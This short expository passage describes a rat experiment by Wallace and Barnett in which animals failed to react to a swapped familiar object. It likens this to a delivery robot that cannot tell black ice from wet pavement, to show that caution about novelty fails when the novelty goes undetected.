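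Animals also miss dangers that look familiar. In a second experiment by Wallace and Barnett, 16 rats had grown used to an object in each of two arms of the maze. When the researchers replaced one with a different object, the rats entered as quickly as before, although they could almost certainly see and feel the difference. So animals might not hesitate at a trap that replaces a familiar object. Black ice where the delivery robot predicts wet pavement poses a similar problem, and making the robot more cautious about new things won't help if it doesn't detect that the ice is new.
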